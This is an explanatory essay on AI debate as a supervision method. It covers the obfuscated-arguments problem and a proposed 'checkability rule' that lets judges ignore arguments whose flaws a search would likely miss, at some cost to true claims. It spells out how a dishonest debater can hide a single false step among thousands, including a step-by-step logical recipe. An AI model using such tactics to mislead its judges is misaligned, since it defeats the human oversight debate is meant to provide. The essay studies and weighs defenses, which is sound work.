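# Should a debate judge reject arguments that cannot be checked? The cost to true but complex claims

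## What is AI debate, and how can an argument be impossible to check?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that the way to win is to tell the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a better training signal than plain human approval, which only helps while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

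That claim can fail when a debater with a false answer builds a long argument for it that contains a mistake nobody can find, including the debater. Under one proposed fix, the checkability rule, the judge gives an argument no weight unless the available search would probably have found a flaw if there were one. The rule can also count against true claims, because some have only long and delicate arguments behind them. Whether it is worth adopting despite this depends partly on how debates work and how easily uncheckable arguments arise.

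### One path down a tree

At the start of a debate, both sides see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end the judge names a winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can't see any further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters don't go through other considerations, such as the beaches, the temperatures in February or the case for Hawaii.

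*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing in software. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, the reviewer picks out the step that calls a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

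The complete case for the software change is an argument tree, in which a claim is broken into subclaims, and those are broken down further until the judge can assess the last ones (the leaves) directly. A debate follows a single path from the top to one leaf. The reviewer wants to win, knows the code and could have attacked any branch, so if the strongest attack ends at a leaf that checks out, the other branches would probably have held too. This inference depends on the quality of the opposition. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Elizabeth Barnes, who had run debate experiments at OpenAI, said that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side was raising the relevant criticisms.

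*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's work on debate in 2019, includes a toy debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims there are 9, when there are 8. To support the claim, the debater has to divide it, and says that 5 of the primes are from 1 to 10 and 4 are from 11 to 20. The second figure is right (11, 13, 17 and 19), but the first is one too high, so the honest debater challenges it. The dishonest debater then divides that claim too, and says that there are 2 primes from 6 to 10. The only one is 7, which a judge can check without counting the primes outside that range.

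However the dishonest debater splits the total between the two halves, at least one half's count will be too high. The same halving narrows even the numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup> to a single number in about a hundred rounds, and the judge then tests that number for primality. But the honest debater needs to know in every round which half contains the lie.

### Soundness and completeness

A debate procedure is sound if false claims do not win, and complete if true claims can win when someone argues them honestly. Similarly, an office that refunds travel costs against receipts is sound if it never pays for a trip that did not happen, and complete if it pays everyone who travelled and hands in honest paperwork. An office that refuses every claim is perfectly sound but useless. The office makes a false acceptance when it pays for a forged receipt, and a false rejection when it refuses a real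 taxi fare because the driver gave no receipt.

If a judge must choose between two opposite answers, accepting the false one always means rejecting the true one. A judge who can leave the question open may fail to accept a true answer without accepting a false one. Irving and colleagues wanted to allow for this by having the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and argues successfully that it is justified. They did not treat the two errors as equally bad: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But they also warned that debate becomes useless if the winning move is always to argue that nobody can know.

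"AI safety via debate" models the judge as an algorithm limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, such a judge can settle the questions in the class P. With one advisor who supplies evidence for it to check, it can settle those in the larger class NP. With two debaters playing perfectly, it can settle those in PSPACE, the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. These include counting the primes in a huge range and finding perfect play in a board game of limited length. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

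### When neither debater can find the mistake

The counting game stops working once the honest debater has limits. Barnes and colleagues analyzed a version in which both debaters can count exactly in short ranges but have to estimate in longer ones. Suppose both know the true total for a very long range, and the dishonest debater claims 8 more than that. The dishonest debater estimates each half and splits the surplus evenly, about 4 to each. The honest debater can't estimate precisely enough to show an excess of 4, and so has to guess which half to challenge.

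Each guess leaves half of the remaining errors in the half of the range that nobody examines. After three rounds about one error remains in the range under discussion, and after ten rounds the chance that any remain there is below 1 per cent (8 in 1,024). By the time the range is short enough to count, the dishonest figure for it is probably correct, so the judge sees nothing wrong.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this kind of trap the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion through a very large number of steps, a few of which are wrong. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can truthfully say only that any one step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases the judge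 faces a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who insists there must be one somewhere.

Their example, from cryptography, is a debate about whether the number RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two very large primes that are extremely hard to find. The honest debater runs a primality test, gets the result that the number is composite (not prime), and supplies a proof that the test is never wrong when it gives this result.

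Such a test does not have to find a factor. One old method uses Fermat's theorem that if N is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*<sup>N−1</sup> leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 15 and *a* = 2, 2<sup>14</sup> leaves remainder 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two separate claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these is false, but the debater chooses X so that both look equally doubtful. The honest debater can only reply that one of them must be wrong, since the primality test is right. If the honest debater could reliably say which one, here and at every further split, it could find a factor in about a thousand steps. That would be a fast way to factor RSA-2048, which neither debater has.

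The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version with many intervals instead of two. The dishonest debater divides the whole range into intervals and claims that each contains no factors. At most two of those claims are false. With a million intervals, a judge who checks one at random has at most a two in a million chance of finding a false claim.

The dishonest debater can also counter that the proof behind the primality test contains an error in some unknown place. If the judge follows one path into each argument, the honest argument will always lead to a correct statement, and the dishonest one almost always will too.

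Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might be able to show the judge that finding a mistake in the test's proof is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find one is evidence that none exists. Failing to find a mistake in the interval claims does not support them in the same way. A judge could also learn to distrust any argument that relies on a problem as notorious as factoring. They worried about arguments without such a warning sign.

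### A recipe for spreading out an error

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building these arguments. The debater starts with an answer to defend, true or not, and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on whatever the opponent challenges. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

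The 50 per cent matters because a lie must be in either the subclaim or the step from it to the answer. An opponent would attack a plainly false subclaim, and would suspect the step if the subclaim were plainly true, but even odds give no clue where to look.

Their example in formal logic shows the arithmetic. Let F be a false claim, and read "A ⇒ F" as "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater picks some A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true and asserts two things:

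(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

Together they prove F, and since F is false exactly one of them is false. Which one depends on A, and nobody in the debate knows whether A is true. If the honest debater challenges (1), the dishonest debater picks another even-odds claim B and offers

(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

and for a challenge to (2) picks a claim C and offers

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

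Each pair does prove the claim above it. If the claim above is true, both members of the pair are true. If it is false, exactly one member is false, and the truth of B or C decides which. That leaves four cases, equally likely if A, B and C are independent:

| Case | The only false leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | (1.1) | 1 in 4 |
| A false, B false | (1.2) | 1 in 4 |
| A true, C true | (2.1) | 1 in 4 |
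| A true, C false | (2.2) | 1 in 4 |

One level down, each of the two statements has a 1 in 2 chance of being the false one. Two levels down, each of the four leaves has a 1 in 4 chance. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false, so the chance that any given leaf is false falls to 1 in 1,024 at ten levels and to less than one in a million at twenty. The reasoning from the leaves up to F remains valid, so an honest debater who is certain that F is false is also certain that one of the leaves is false, but has no reason to suspect any leaf more than another.

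This shows that a lie can be spread as thin as one likes, but not that the result could pass for ordinary reasoning, which the recipe also requires. Few honest arguments contain the sentence "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". The evidence on whether such a lie could pass for ordinary reasoning comes from people arguing about physics.

### The human debates on physics problems

The OpenAI team had no AI systems that could debate well enough to study, so people stood in for them. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems are short, tricky and need little calculation. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts.

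In the early rounds, the debaters exchanged free text of up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show many transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen no arguments or only a single explanation. They dropped the plan, partly because the workers rushed. But according to Barnes and colleagues, the debates were still unreliable with bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem. The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes for reading and deciding, and kept changing the rules to try to reach that target.

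The team responded to most of the dishonest tactics they saw by changing the rules. When debaters dodged questions, the team made each side state a few short claims, let the other side object, and then focused the debate on one disputed objection. When debaters shifted the meaning of their words, such as whether "the iceberg" included the air inside it, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. With human players they could only approximate the copy, for instance by bringing in a teammate who had read only as far as the original statement. They found no rule change that solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

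By August 2020 the team wanted outsiders to attack the rules. Barnes advertised for people who knew physics well and were good at argument and deception to play the dishonest side. The team would train their honest opponents and pay them $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. The team planned to run a small pilot first.

Judges recruited through the site Positly gave poor verdicts, apparently from inattention or weak critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano report that the team then screened candidates and accepted those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The experiment needed judges who would follow an argument carefully but could not work out the physics for themselves.

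In 2019, before anyone had a method for constructing uncheckable arguments, Barnes came across one while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not identify the error.

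In 2020, Barnes and Christiano built such arguments on purpose. They published dishonest argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and wrote that there seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw in any of them without looking at every node. As far as they could tell, they could do the same for every physics question they had been studying. Length alone did not distinguish the dishonest trees, because the honest ones were long too.

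These findings are informal. Neither account reports how often dishonest debaters won with obfuscated arguments or how often judges erred. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could spot the mistake, the reply was "Not systematically". In the interview with Filan, Barnes said the team had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could get good at producing them. But the team had not robustly shown this by experiment, and she did not think other people should necessarily believe it based on the team's work. She added that she might find such an argument fishy if it was about mechanics, where she had some feel for which approaches are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

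Later authors have sometimes stated the result more firmly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work and call it a likely outcome of debate in some settings. The pipes episode supports the first claim. The second rests on theory and the team's own judgement, not on a count of cases.

Barnes has since suggested that the problem might be narrower than it looked. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, she pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors. In other subjects this may often be hard, and people may be able to know that it is hard, because a lie that large would soon contradict itself.

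## What does the rule ask of the judge, and why does it stop obfuscated arguments?

The physics debates led Barnes and Christiano to think that a judge might have to trust only arguments whose flaws would be found by following branches at random, unless someone could identify a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws. Under the checkability rule, the judge must apply this limit.

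The rule requires a search budget, which is how much checking the judge and debaters can do before the verdict. The judge estimates D, the probability that a search of this size would find a fatal flaw if the argument had one, and compares it with a bar, say 95 per cent. If D reaches the bar and the search finds no fatal flaw, the argument counts. If D falls short, the argument gets no weight, even if nobody found a flaw.

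D describes the search for mistakes, not the argument itself. A judge may think an argument is 90 per cent likely to be right and still have to set it aside, because a mistake in it would probably have gone unnoticed. Setting it aside means the judge believes what they would have believed if nobody had made the argument. This does not count against the claim, and which verdict should follow is a separate question.

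The rule matters most when the budget runs out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions with plausible but misleading arguments that take a lot of counter-argument to refute. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge "runs out of patience" and decides on a surface impression. Under the checkability rule, the judge should give no weight to how plausible such an argument looks.

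### How often a random search finds the flaw

Suppose an argument has n steps, k of them are wrong, and the judge checks m steps picked at random. One check misses the wrong steps with probability 1 − k/n. If the picks are independent, all m checks miss with probability (1 − k/n)<sup>m</sup>, so the chance of hitting at least one wrong step is

D = 1 − (1 − k/n)<sup>m</sup>

This allows the judge to pick the same step twice. A judge who never repeats a step does slightly better, but the difference is tiny when m is much smaller than n.

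Suppose an election has 10,000 ballots, and the reading of each ballot is one step in the argument that the declared winner won. If the count is 5,001 to 4,999 and one ballot was wrongly credited to the winner, the true result is a tie. A judge who rechecks 100 ballots at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding that ballot.

Suppose this judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the count is right and that it contains one such error. A correct count always passes the 100 checks, and a count with one error passes 99 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the judge's belief that the count is right should be

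0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 50.3 per cent

A hundred clean ballots have moved the judge by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Now suppose the count is 7,000 to 3,000. The result is wrong only if at least 2,000 of the winner's ballots belong to the loser. If a fifth of all the ballots are wrong, 20 random checks find at least one of them about 98.8 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>20</sup> is about 0.012). A clean result now raises the judge's confidence in the win from 50 per cent to 98.9 per cent, with a fifth of the effort.

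To reach a bar of 95 per cent, the judge would have to recheck 9,500 different ballots in the close election but only 14 in the landslide. Fourteen would also be enough for a million ballots if a fifth of them had to be wrong for the result to be wrong. Whether a judge can check a long argument depends on the share of its steps that would have to fail for its conclusion to be wrong, so length alone does not make it uncheckable.

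The landslide also shows that the word "flaw" in the rule has to mean enough errors to overturn the conclusion. If 500 of the 10,000 ballots are wrong, the winner still won, but 20 checks will find at least one error about 64 per cent of the time. A judge who rejected the result at the first error would often reject a correct one. With 200 checks, the judge could count errors instead, expecting about 10 if 500 ballots are wrong and about 40 if 2,000 are.

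This is in slight tension with the original design of debate. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to win by pointing out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, because otherwise a debate could not reduce a large tree of arguments to a single line of the most disputed points. That is reasonable when every part of the case has to hold, but one bad piece of evidence does little to show that a case is wrong when the case rests on many pieces and would still hold without some of them.

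### Why not just discount the unchecked steps?

A softer rule would let an uncheckable argument count for a little. In the close election, the judge would move only from 50 to 50.3 per cent. This is the correct use of the evidence, and it also protects against liars if the judge gets the numbers right. A debater whose count contains the error gains a quarter of a point 99 per cent of the time but loses all 50 points the other 1 per cent, so a debater who lies loses about a quarter of a point on average.

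A liar can benefit when the judge gets the numbers wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks that 100 checks would find the error half the time. A clean result then raises the judge's confidence to 67 per cent, and the liar gains 16 points on average. A strict cutoff ignores the small amount of real evidence in a clean result, but the judge can apply it knowing only that D is well below the bar, without working out whether D is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

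There is some evidence that AI judges misread small amounts of checking. In a small experiment reported in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, Marcellino (2026) had language models debate questions about invented worlds. The debaters could read a description of the world. The judge could not, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. With no checks, the stronger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9 per cent of 318 debates. The figure was 9.4 per cent with two checks, 5.3 per cent with five, and zero with twenty, though the twenty-check result comes from only 39 debates.

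Only part of that rise came from giving passed checks too much weight. In about 60 per cent of the stronger judge's new mistakes, the checking model had contradicted a true statement by the honest debater. With two checks, the dishonest debater's win rate with the weaker judge rose from 18.6 to 26.1 per cent. In about 80 per cent of the weaker judge's new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, saw it confirmed, and trusted the rest of the argument more.

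### Bowman's standard

Bowman (2023) proposed a related standard in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. The judge should settle a two-choice question with high confidence only after seeing "fully satisfactory" reasons for one answer. If the case is incomplete, the judge should stay at 50–50, even if one debater argued better, answered every objection and cooperated with the judge's questions. Bowman was content for many debates to end this way as long as the judge is right in those that are settled.

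*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) quotes an agenda written by Bowman and his colleague Tamera Lanham, which lists "graceful failures" among its features. This means a debate can end undecided, so an obfuscated argument doesn't force the judge into a decision. For simplicity, Radhakrishnan and colleagues made the judge pick an answer every time in their own experiments, but they explain why letting the judge abstain makes lying harder. Ideally, a dishonest debater then wins only if the opponent fails to rebut the dishonest argument and the judge finds that argument sufficient and the honest one insufficient. They add that letting the judge abstain also makes the honest debater's job significantly harder.

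The checkability rule lets the judge accept an argument without seeing most of it, provided that the search would have exposed a fatal flaw. Bowman, by contrast, expects the judge to go through everything, and thinks a winning case will often be "pretty close to a proof". When an audience member asked what happens if both debaters lack the right theory and so miss the same mistake, he answered that the human has to verify the sources and the logic directly. He did not want the result of any single debate to depend on the opponent raising the right objection. His standard rules out debates in which a judge looks up one library version and infers that a whole software change is sound.

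In another way, his standard is looser, because it sets no budget or probability, and an easily satisfied judge will accept bad arguments under it. Bowman reports about 84 per cent accuracy in the later stages of experiments with human debaters and judges, on questions about long stories that the judges could see only in excerpts. The judges still settled confidently on the wrong answer in 6 or 7 per cent of questions, after months of practice.

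These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscation. Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023), who report them in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They point out that their debates differed from OpenAI's in several ways, including the use of quotations as evidence and questions from the judge. The stories also limited how much there was to argue about. Bowman noted that in a long enough debate, the debaters would end up quoting the entire story, and the judge could just read it. An obfuscated argument hides a flaw among a huge number of steps, which is hard to do when the whole dispute is about a text that takes under an hour to read.

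### Small arguments, robust arguments and good opponents

An argument can meet the bar because it is small enough to check in full, because it is robust, or because an opponent could go straight to any fatal flaw. The table compares these three cases with a long, fragile argument that has no such opponent. The last column gives the judge's belief that the argument is sound after the search finds no flaw, starting from 50 per cent.

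| Argument | Search | Chance of finding a fatal flaw | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, one error is fatal | Every step | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 steps, 2,000 errors are fatal | 20 random checks | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 steps, one error is fatal | An opponent who would find it 95% of the time | 95% | 95.2% |
| 10,000 steps, one error is fatal | 100 random checks | 1% | 50.3% |

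Debate adds little when the argument is small. Barnes and Christiano observe that with a large enough budget, both debaters could write out their proofs in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. A reader of their post suggested a version in which each debater writes a full argument in advance and the opponent quotes any passage that lacks support. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. This version limits the judge to the complexity class MA, the questions whose answers have a proof that a fast checker can verify with the help of random choices. The original hope was that debate would let the judge answer all questions in the class PSPACE.

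Even when a robust argument is far too long to write out, a judge can sample it without a skilled opponent, as in the landslide election.

Debate improves on spot-checking because of the good opponent. An opponent who understands the argument does not pick steps at random, so the formula for random checks no longer applies. If the judge has reason to think that a code reviewer would have found a serious bug 95 per cent of the time, and the reviewer names none, that is strong evidence that the code has no serious bug, even though it is long and a single bug could ruin it.

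### Why an obfuscated argument earns nothing

An obfuscated argument fails on all of these counts because it is long and fragile, and its flaw is hidden from both debaters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing", so the judge can use only the formula for random checks.

At ten levels of the logical recipe described earlier, a hundred random checks have a less than 10 per cent chance of finding the one false statement among 1,024. Ten more levels cut the chance to about one in ten thousand. A debater can always hide the flaw from a given number of checks by adding levels, but each added level also puts the argument further below the rule's standard.

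Making the argument smaller doesn't help the author either. With six levels there are only 64 statements, and a judge with 100 checks can read them all. The argument passes the test for checkability, but the judge finds the lie. In general, if the bar is 95 per cent and the judge's estimates are right, the search will find the flaw in any eligible flawed argument at least 95 per cent of the time. So at most 5 per cent of flawed arguments can get through, however clever their authors are.

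That limit applies to one argument at a time. A dishonest debater who offers twenty separate arguments, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving, would get at least one past the judge about 64 per cent of the time. The judge therefore has to set the budget and the bar for the debate as a whole, or count the failed arguments against the debater who made them.

In Bowman's setup, each debater's training reward depends on the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, so a judge who stays at 50–50 rewards neither side. A debater that learns from these rewards has no reason to obfuscate.

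Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a similar effect without asking the judge to assess the search. In their protocol, one debater splits a claim into q subclaims and the opponent assigns a probability to each. The first debater earns a reward by picking a subclaim whose probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one subclaim is false and nobody can tell which. The opponent gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The first debater will almost certainly pick a true one, where the opponent's probability is off by only 1/q. With ten subclaims the error is 0.1, and after another round of obfuscation it is at most 0.01. The reward shrinks as the error does, so the opponent wins when neither side can locate a flaw.

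Random checking is a poor way to train debaters, even if it eventually catches liars. With q subclaims per round and d rounds, an opponent who picks branches at random needs q<sup>d</sup> debates on average to catch a single hidden flaw. For ten subclaims and four rounds, that is 10,000 debates.

### What the judge has to get right

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge's estimate of D. For random checks, the judge has to know how many errors would be fatal, which is easy to get wrong. A single error would defeat a case built on fifty studies that agree if all fifty relied on the same faulty instrument. The case would still look robust, since losing a few studies would not seem to matter, and rechecking the calculations in twenty of them would not reveal the fault.

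The formula also assumes that a judge will recognise a wrong step when checking it. If the judge notices only half the time, the 20 checks in the landslide election find an error about 88 per cent of the time instead of 98.8, which falls short of a 95 per cent bar. Errors can be missed in a small argument too. Mathematicians could read the whole of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In the physics debates, the claims at the bottom of the tree were often not clear-cut either. Barnes and Christiano give a partial honest tree in which the two sides' largest disagreement at the leaves was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. They write that a judge would often need to be at least 99 per cent confident about a leaf to favour the honest side, which is "probably unreasonable".

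Judges must also be willing to withhold belief. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates on coding and reasoning problems in which the debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong. When both were wrong, weak AI judges tended to endorse arguments that sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. The result suggests that a judge would need training to follow the checkability rule, but it doesn't show that the rule fails, because these judges had not been following it.

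The hardest thing to estimate is how good the opponent is at finding flaws. An honest debater with a long, fragile and correct argument has to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. According to Barnes and Christiano, this can fail because the opponent might in fact have missed a mistake. Even if the opponent would have found it, the honest debater may not know that, or may know it for a reason that can't be conveyed in a debate, such as an intuition built up from many examples.

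A reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step but said it faces the same difficulty. A physicist's sense of which approaches get messy may well be reliable, but a judge who has not worked through the same problems cannot check it.

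## Why does the rule also reject true claims?

Under the checkability rule, a judge ignores an argument when the available search would probably have missed a flaw if there were one. This can be the case even when the argument has no flaw. Some true claims are supported only by long and fragile arguments, and the judge has to ignore those arguments too.

Barnes and Christiano argued in 2020 that a judge often cannot tell which uncheckable arguments are honest, and so cannot make an exception for them.

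### Two cases that look the same to the judge

An honest argument can resemble an obfuscated one. Suppose both debaters know that a conclusion is true. The argument for it is correct but very long, and a few wrong steps would invalidate it. The dishonest debater claims that it contains such errors but admits to not knowing where they are.

When a true argument is too complex to check, the judge sees the same thing as with an obfuscated one. One debater says a flaw is unlikely, and the other says one is likely but can't locate it. The honest debater defends the argument if its conclusion is true and doubts it if the conclusion is false, but the judge doesn't know which case this is.

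The same thing can happen in chess. A grandmaster claims that White can force checkmate from a certain position. To convince a beginner, the grandmaster would have to show a winning answer to everything Black might try. If Black has three possible replies on each of ten moves, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 lines of play. The beginner can see whether one line ends in checkmate but can't go through all of the lines, and a single line in which Black escapes would make the claim false.

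If Black has one escape, on the last move of one line, a beginner who plays through 100 random lines has about a 1 in 590 chance of finding it. A beginner who misses it sees 100 checkmates, the same result as in a position where White really does win.

Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments have some telltale sign. One possible sign is that the argument isn't the debater's real reason for holding the belief, but this is often true of honest debaters too. They may have reached the answer through an intuition or a shortcut, as the grandmaster did instead of looking at 59,049 lines. If the judge wouldn't accept that reasoning, they have to build a longer argument.

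The comparison also holds only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have pointed out a flaw if there were one.

### How far any judge can tell them apart

Total variation distance, δ, is a standard measure of how different two sources of random outcomes are. It is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probabilities under the two sources. It is 0 if the sources are identical, and 1 if some event always happens with one source and never with the other.

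Here, one source produces transcripts of debates about honest complex arguments, and the other produces transcripts of debates about obfuscated ones. "The judge accepts the argument" is an event, so its probability can't differ between the two sources by more than δ:

P(accept | honest) − P(accept | obfuscated) ≤ δ

If δ is 2 per cent and the judge accepts at most 5 per cent of the obfuscated arguments, the judge can accept at most 7 per cent of the honest ones, even though their claims are true. A cleverer judge would face the same limit, because the inequality holds for every way of deciding from the transcript.

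A δ of 2 per cent can easily arise. With ten levels, the logical recipe described earlier produces a false argument with 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Suppose an honest argument has the same form but no false leaf, and the judge checks 20 different leaves. The transcripts differ only if the judge checks the false leaf, and the chance of that is 20 in 1,024, or just under 2 per cent.

This judge can't accept 7 per cent of the honest arguments. About 98 per cent of the obfuscated transcripts contain no sign of the false leaf, so the judge can't tell them from honest ones and has to accept both at the same rate. Keeping false acceptances to 5 per cent limits that rate to 5.1 per cent (5 divided by 0.98). To accept 95 per cent of the honest arguments under the same limit, the judge would have to check 971 of the 1,024 leaves.

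The 2020 team did not measure how much real transcripts differed from each other. They would differ more if obfuscated arguments had recognisable stylistic habits, but a debater trained to win has a reason to drop any habit the judge learns to punish.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this kind for argument trees in general. If a claim is true and the judge can check at most m leaves, some change to the leaves makes the claim false while changing the judge's chance of accepting it by no more than m/ρ, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For a chain of n steps that must all hold, ρ is n.

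The proof for a chain of n steps uses the judge's limit of m checks. The judge's chances of checking each step add up to at most m, so at least one step has a chance of m/n or less of being checked. If that step is made false, the debate runs exactly as before unless the judge checks it. With 1,000 steps and 20 checks, the judge's chance of accepting this false claim is within 2 percentage points of the chance of accepting the true one.

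Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. If 50 of 99 papers support it, one bad paper among them reverses the majority. By their definition ρ is then 50, so checking five papers can separate the true case from the false one by at most 10 percentage points. If two thirds of the papers support the claim, at least a quarter of those would have to be bad for the majority to be false. Then ρ is only 4, and if the claim were false, eleven random checks among the supporting papers would find a bad one about 96 per cent of the time.

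The theorem holds even when the judge sees the whole tree, chooses each check based on earlier answers and has an honest opponent's help. But it treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn whether a leaf is true is to ask about that leaf. A judge might do better with some other reason to think that a step could not be false, or that a false step would have been found. Li and colleagues conclude that any better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption.

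### The honest trees from the physics debates

This matters because honest arguments are often neither short nor robust. Barnes and Christiano published two unfinished honest argument trees for their physics problems. One had about 30 nodes when they had expanded less than half of it. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when they had reached a leaf on only one branch.

In the tree with about 30 nodes mentioned earlier, the debaters' biggest disagreement at a leaf was about 100 per cent against 96, and judges would often have to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side. This is because of the team's scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the honest debater gives a statement a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96 per cent. Under the standard logarithmic version of the rule, the honest debater scores higher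 only if the judge is more than about 98.9 per cent sure that the statement is true. A judge who is 97 per cent sure would still side with the dishonest debater.

A doubt of four points about one leaf seems harmless, but doubts build up along a chain. If an argument has 30 steps that must all hold, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument holds is

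0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74

If a judge is 96 per cent sure of each step in a 30-step argument and treats the steps as independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.29. A dishonest debater can therefore make a sound argument look more likely to fail than to hold by lowering the judge's confidence in each step by no more than four points. With 60 steps, 99 per cent confidence in each gives only 55 per cent confidence in the whole. To be 95 per cent sure of a 30-step argument, the judge needs to be about 99.8 per cent sure of every step.

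These figures assume that errors in different steps are independent. If the steps are either all correct or all wrong, perhaps because they all rely on the same textbook, the chance that all 30 are correct could be as high as 99 per cent. If no two errors occur together, it is 70 per cent.

A larger search budget doesn't remove this kind of doubt, because a judge with 100 checks could read all 30 steps and still be only 99 per cent sure of each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. This suspicion is reasonable given what the judge can see, but it will rule out some true conclusions.

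Two incomplete trees are thin evidence about honest arguments in general, and one of them was weak. Barnes and Christiano admit that the honest side would probably lose if the debate reached one node in the iceberg tree, because the tree's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages were available to quote. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

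Barnes later wrote, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that the honest debaters in the experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

### What experts know but can't lay out

Better tactics may not be enough for some true claims. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident of an answer even though they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson could check at every step.

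The rule rejects some true claims partly because experts have concepts that make their arguments shorter. A grandmaster can tell another grandmaster that Black's king has nowhere to go and that the other black pieces are too far away to help. A beginner would have to work through thousands of lines of play to check that. Experts also trust their concepts because of experience. If White has won nearly every similar position the grandmaster has seen, that is a good reason to believe White will win this one, but it isn't a step-by-step argument from simpler principles.

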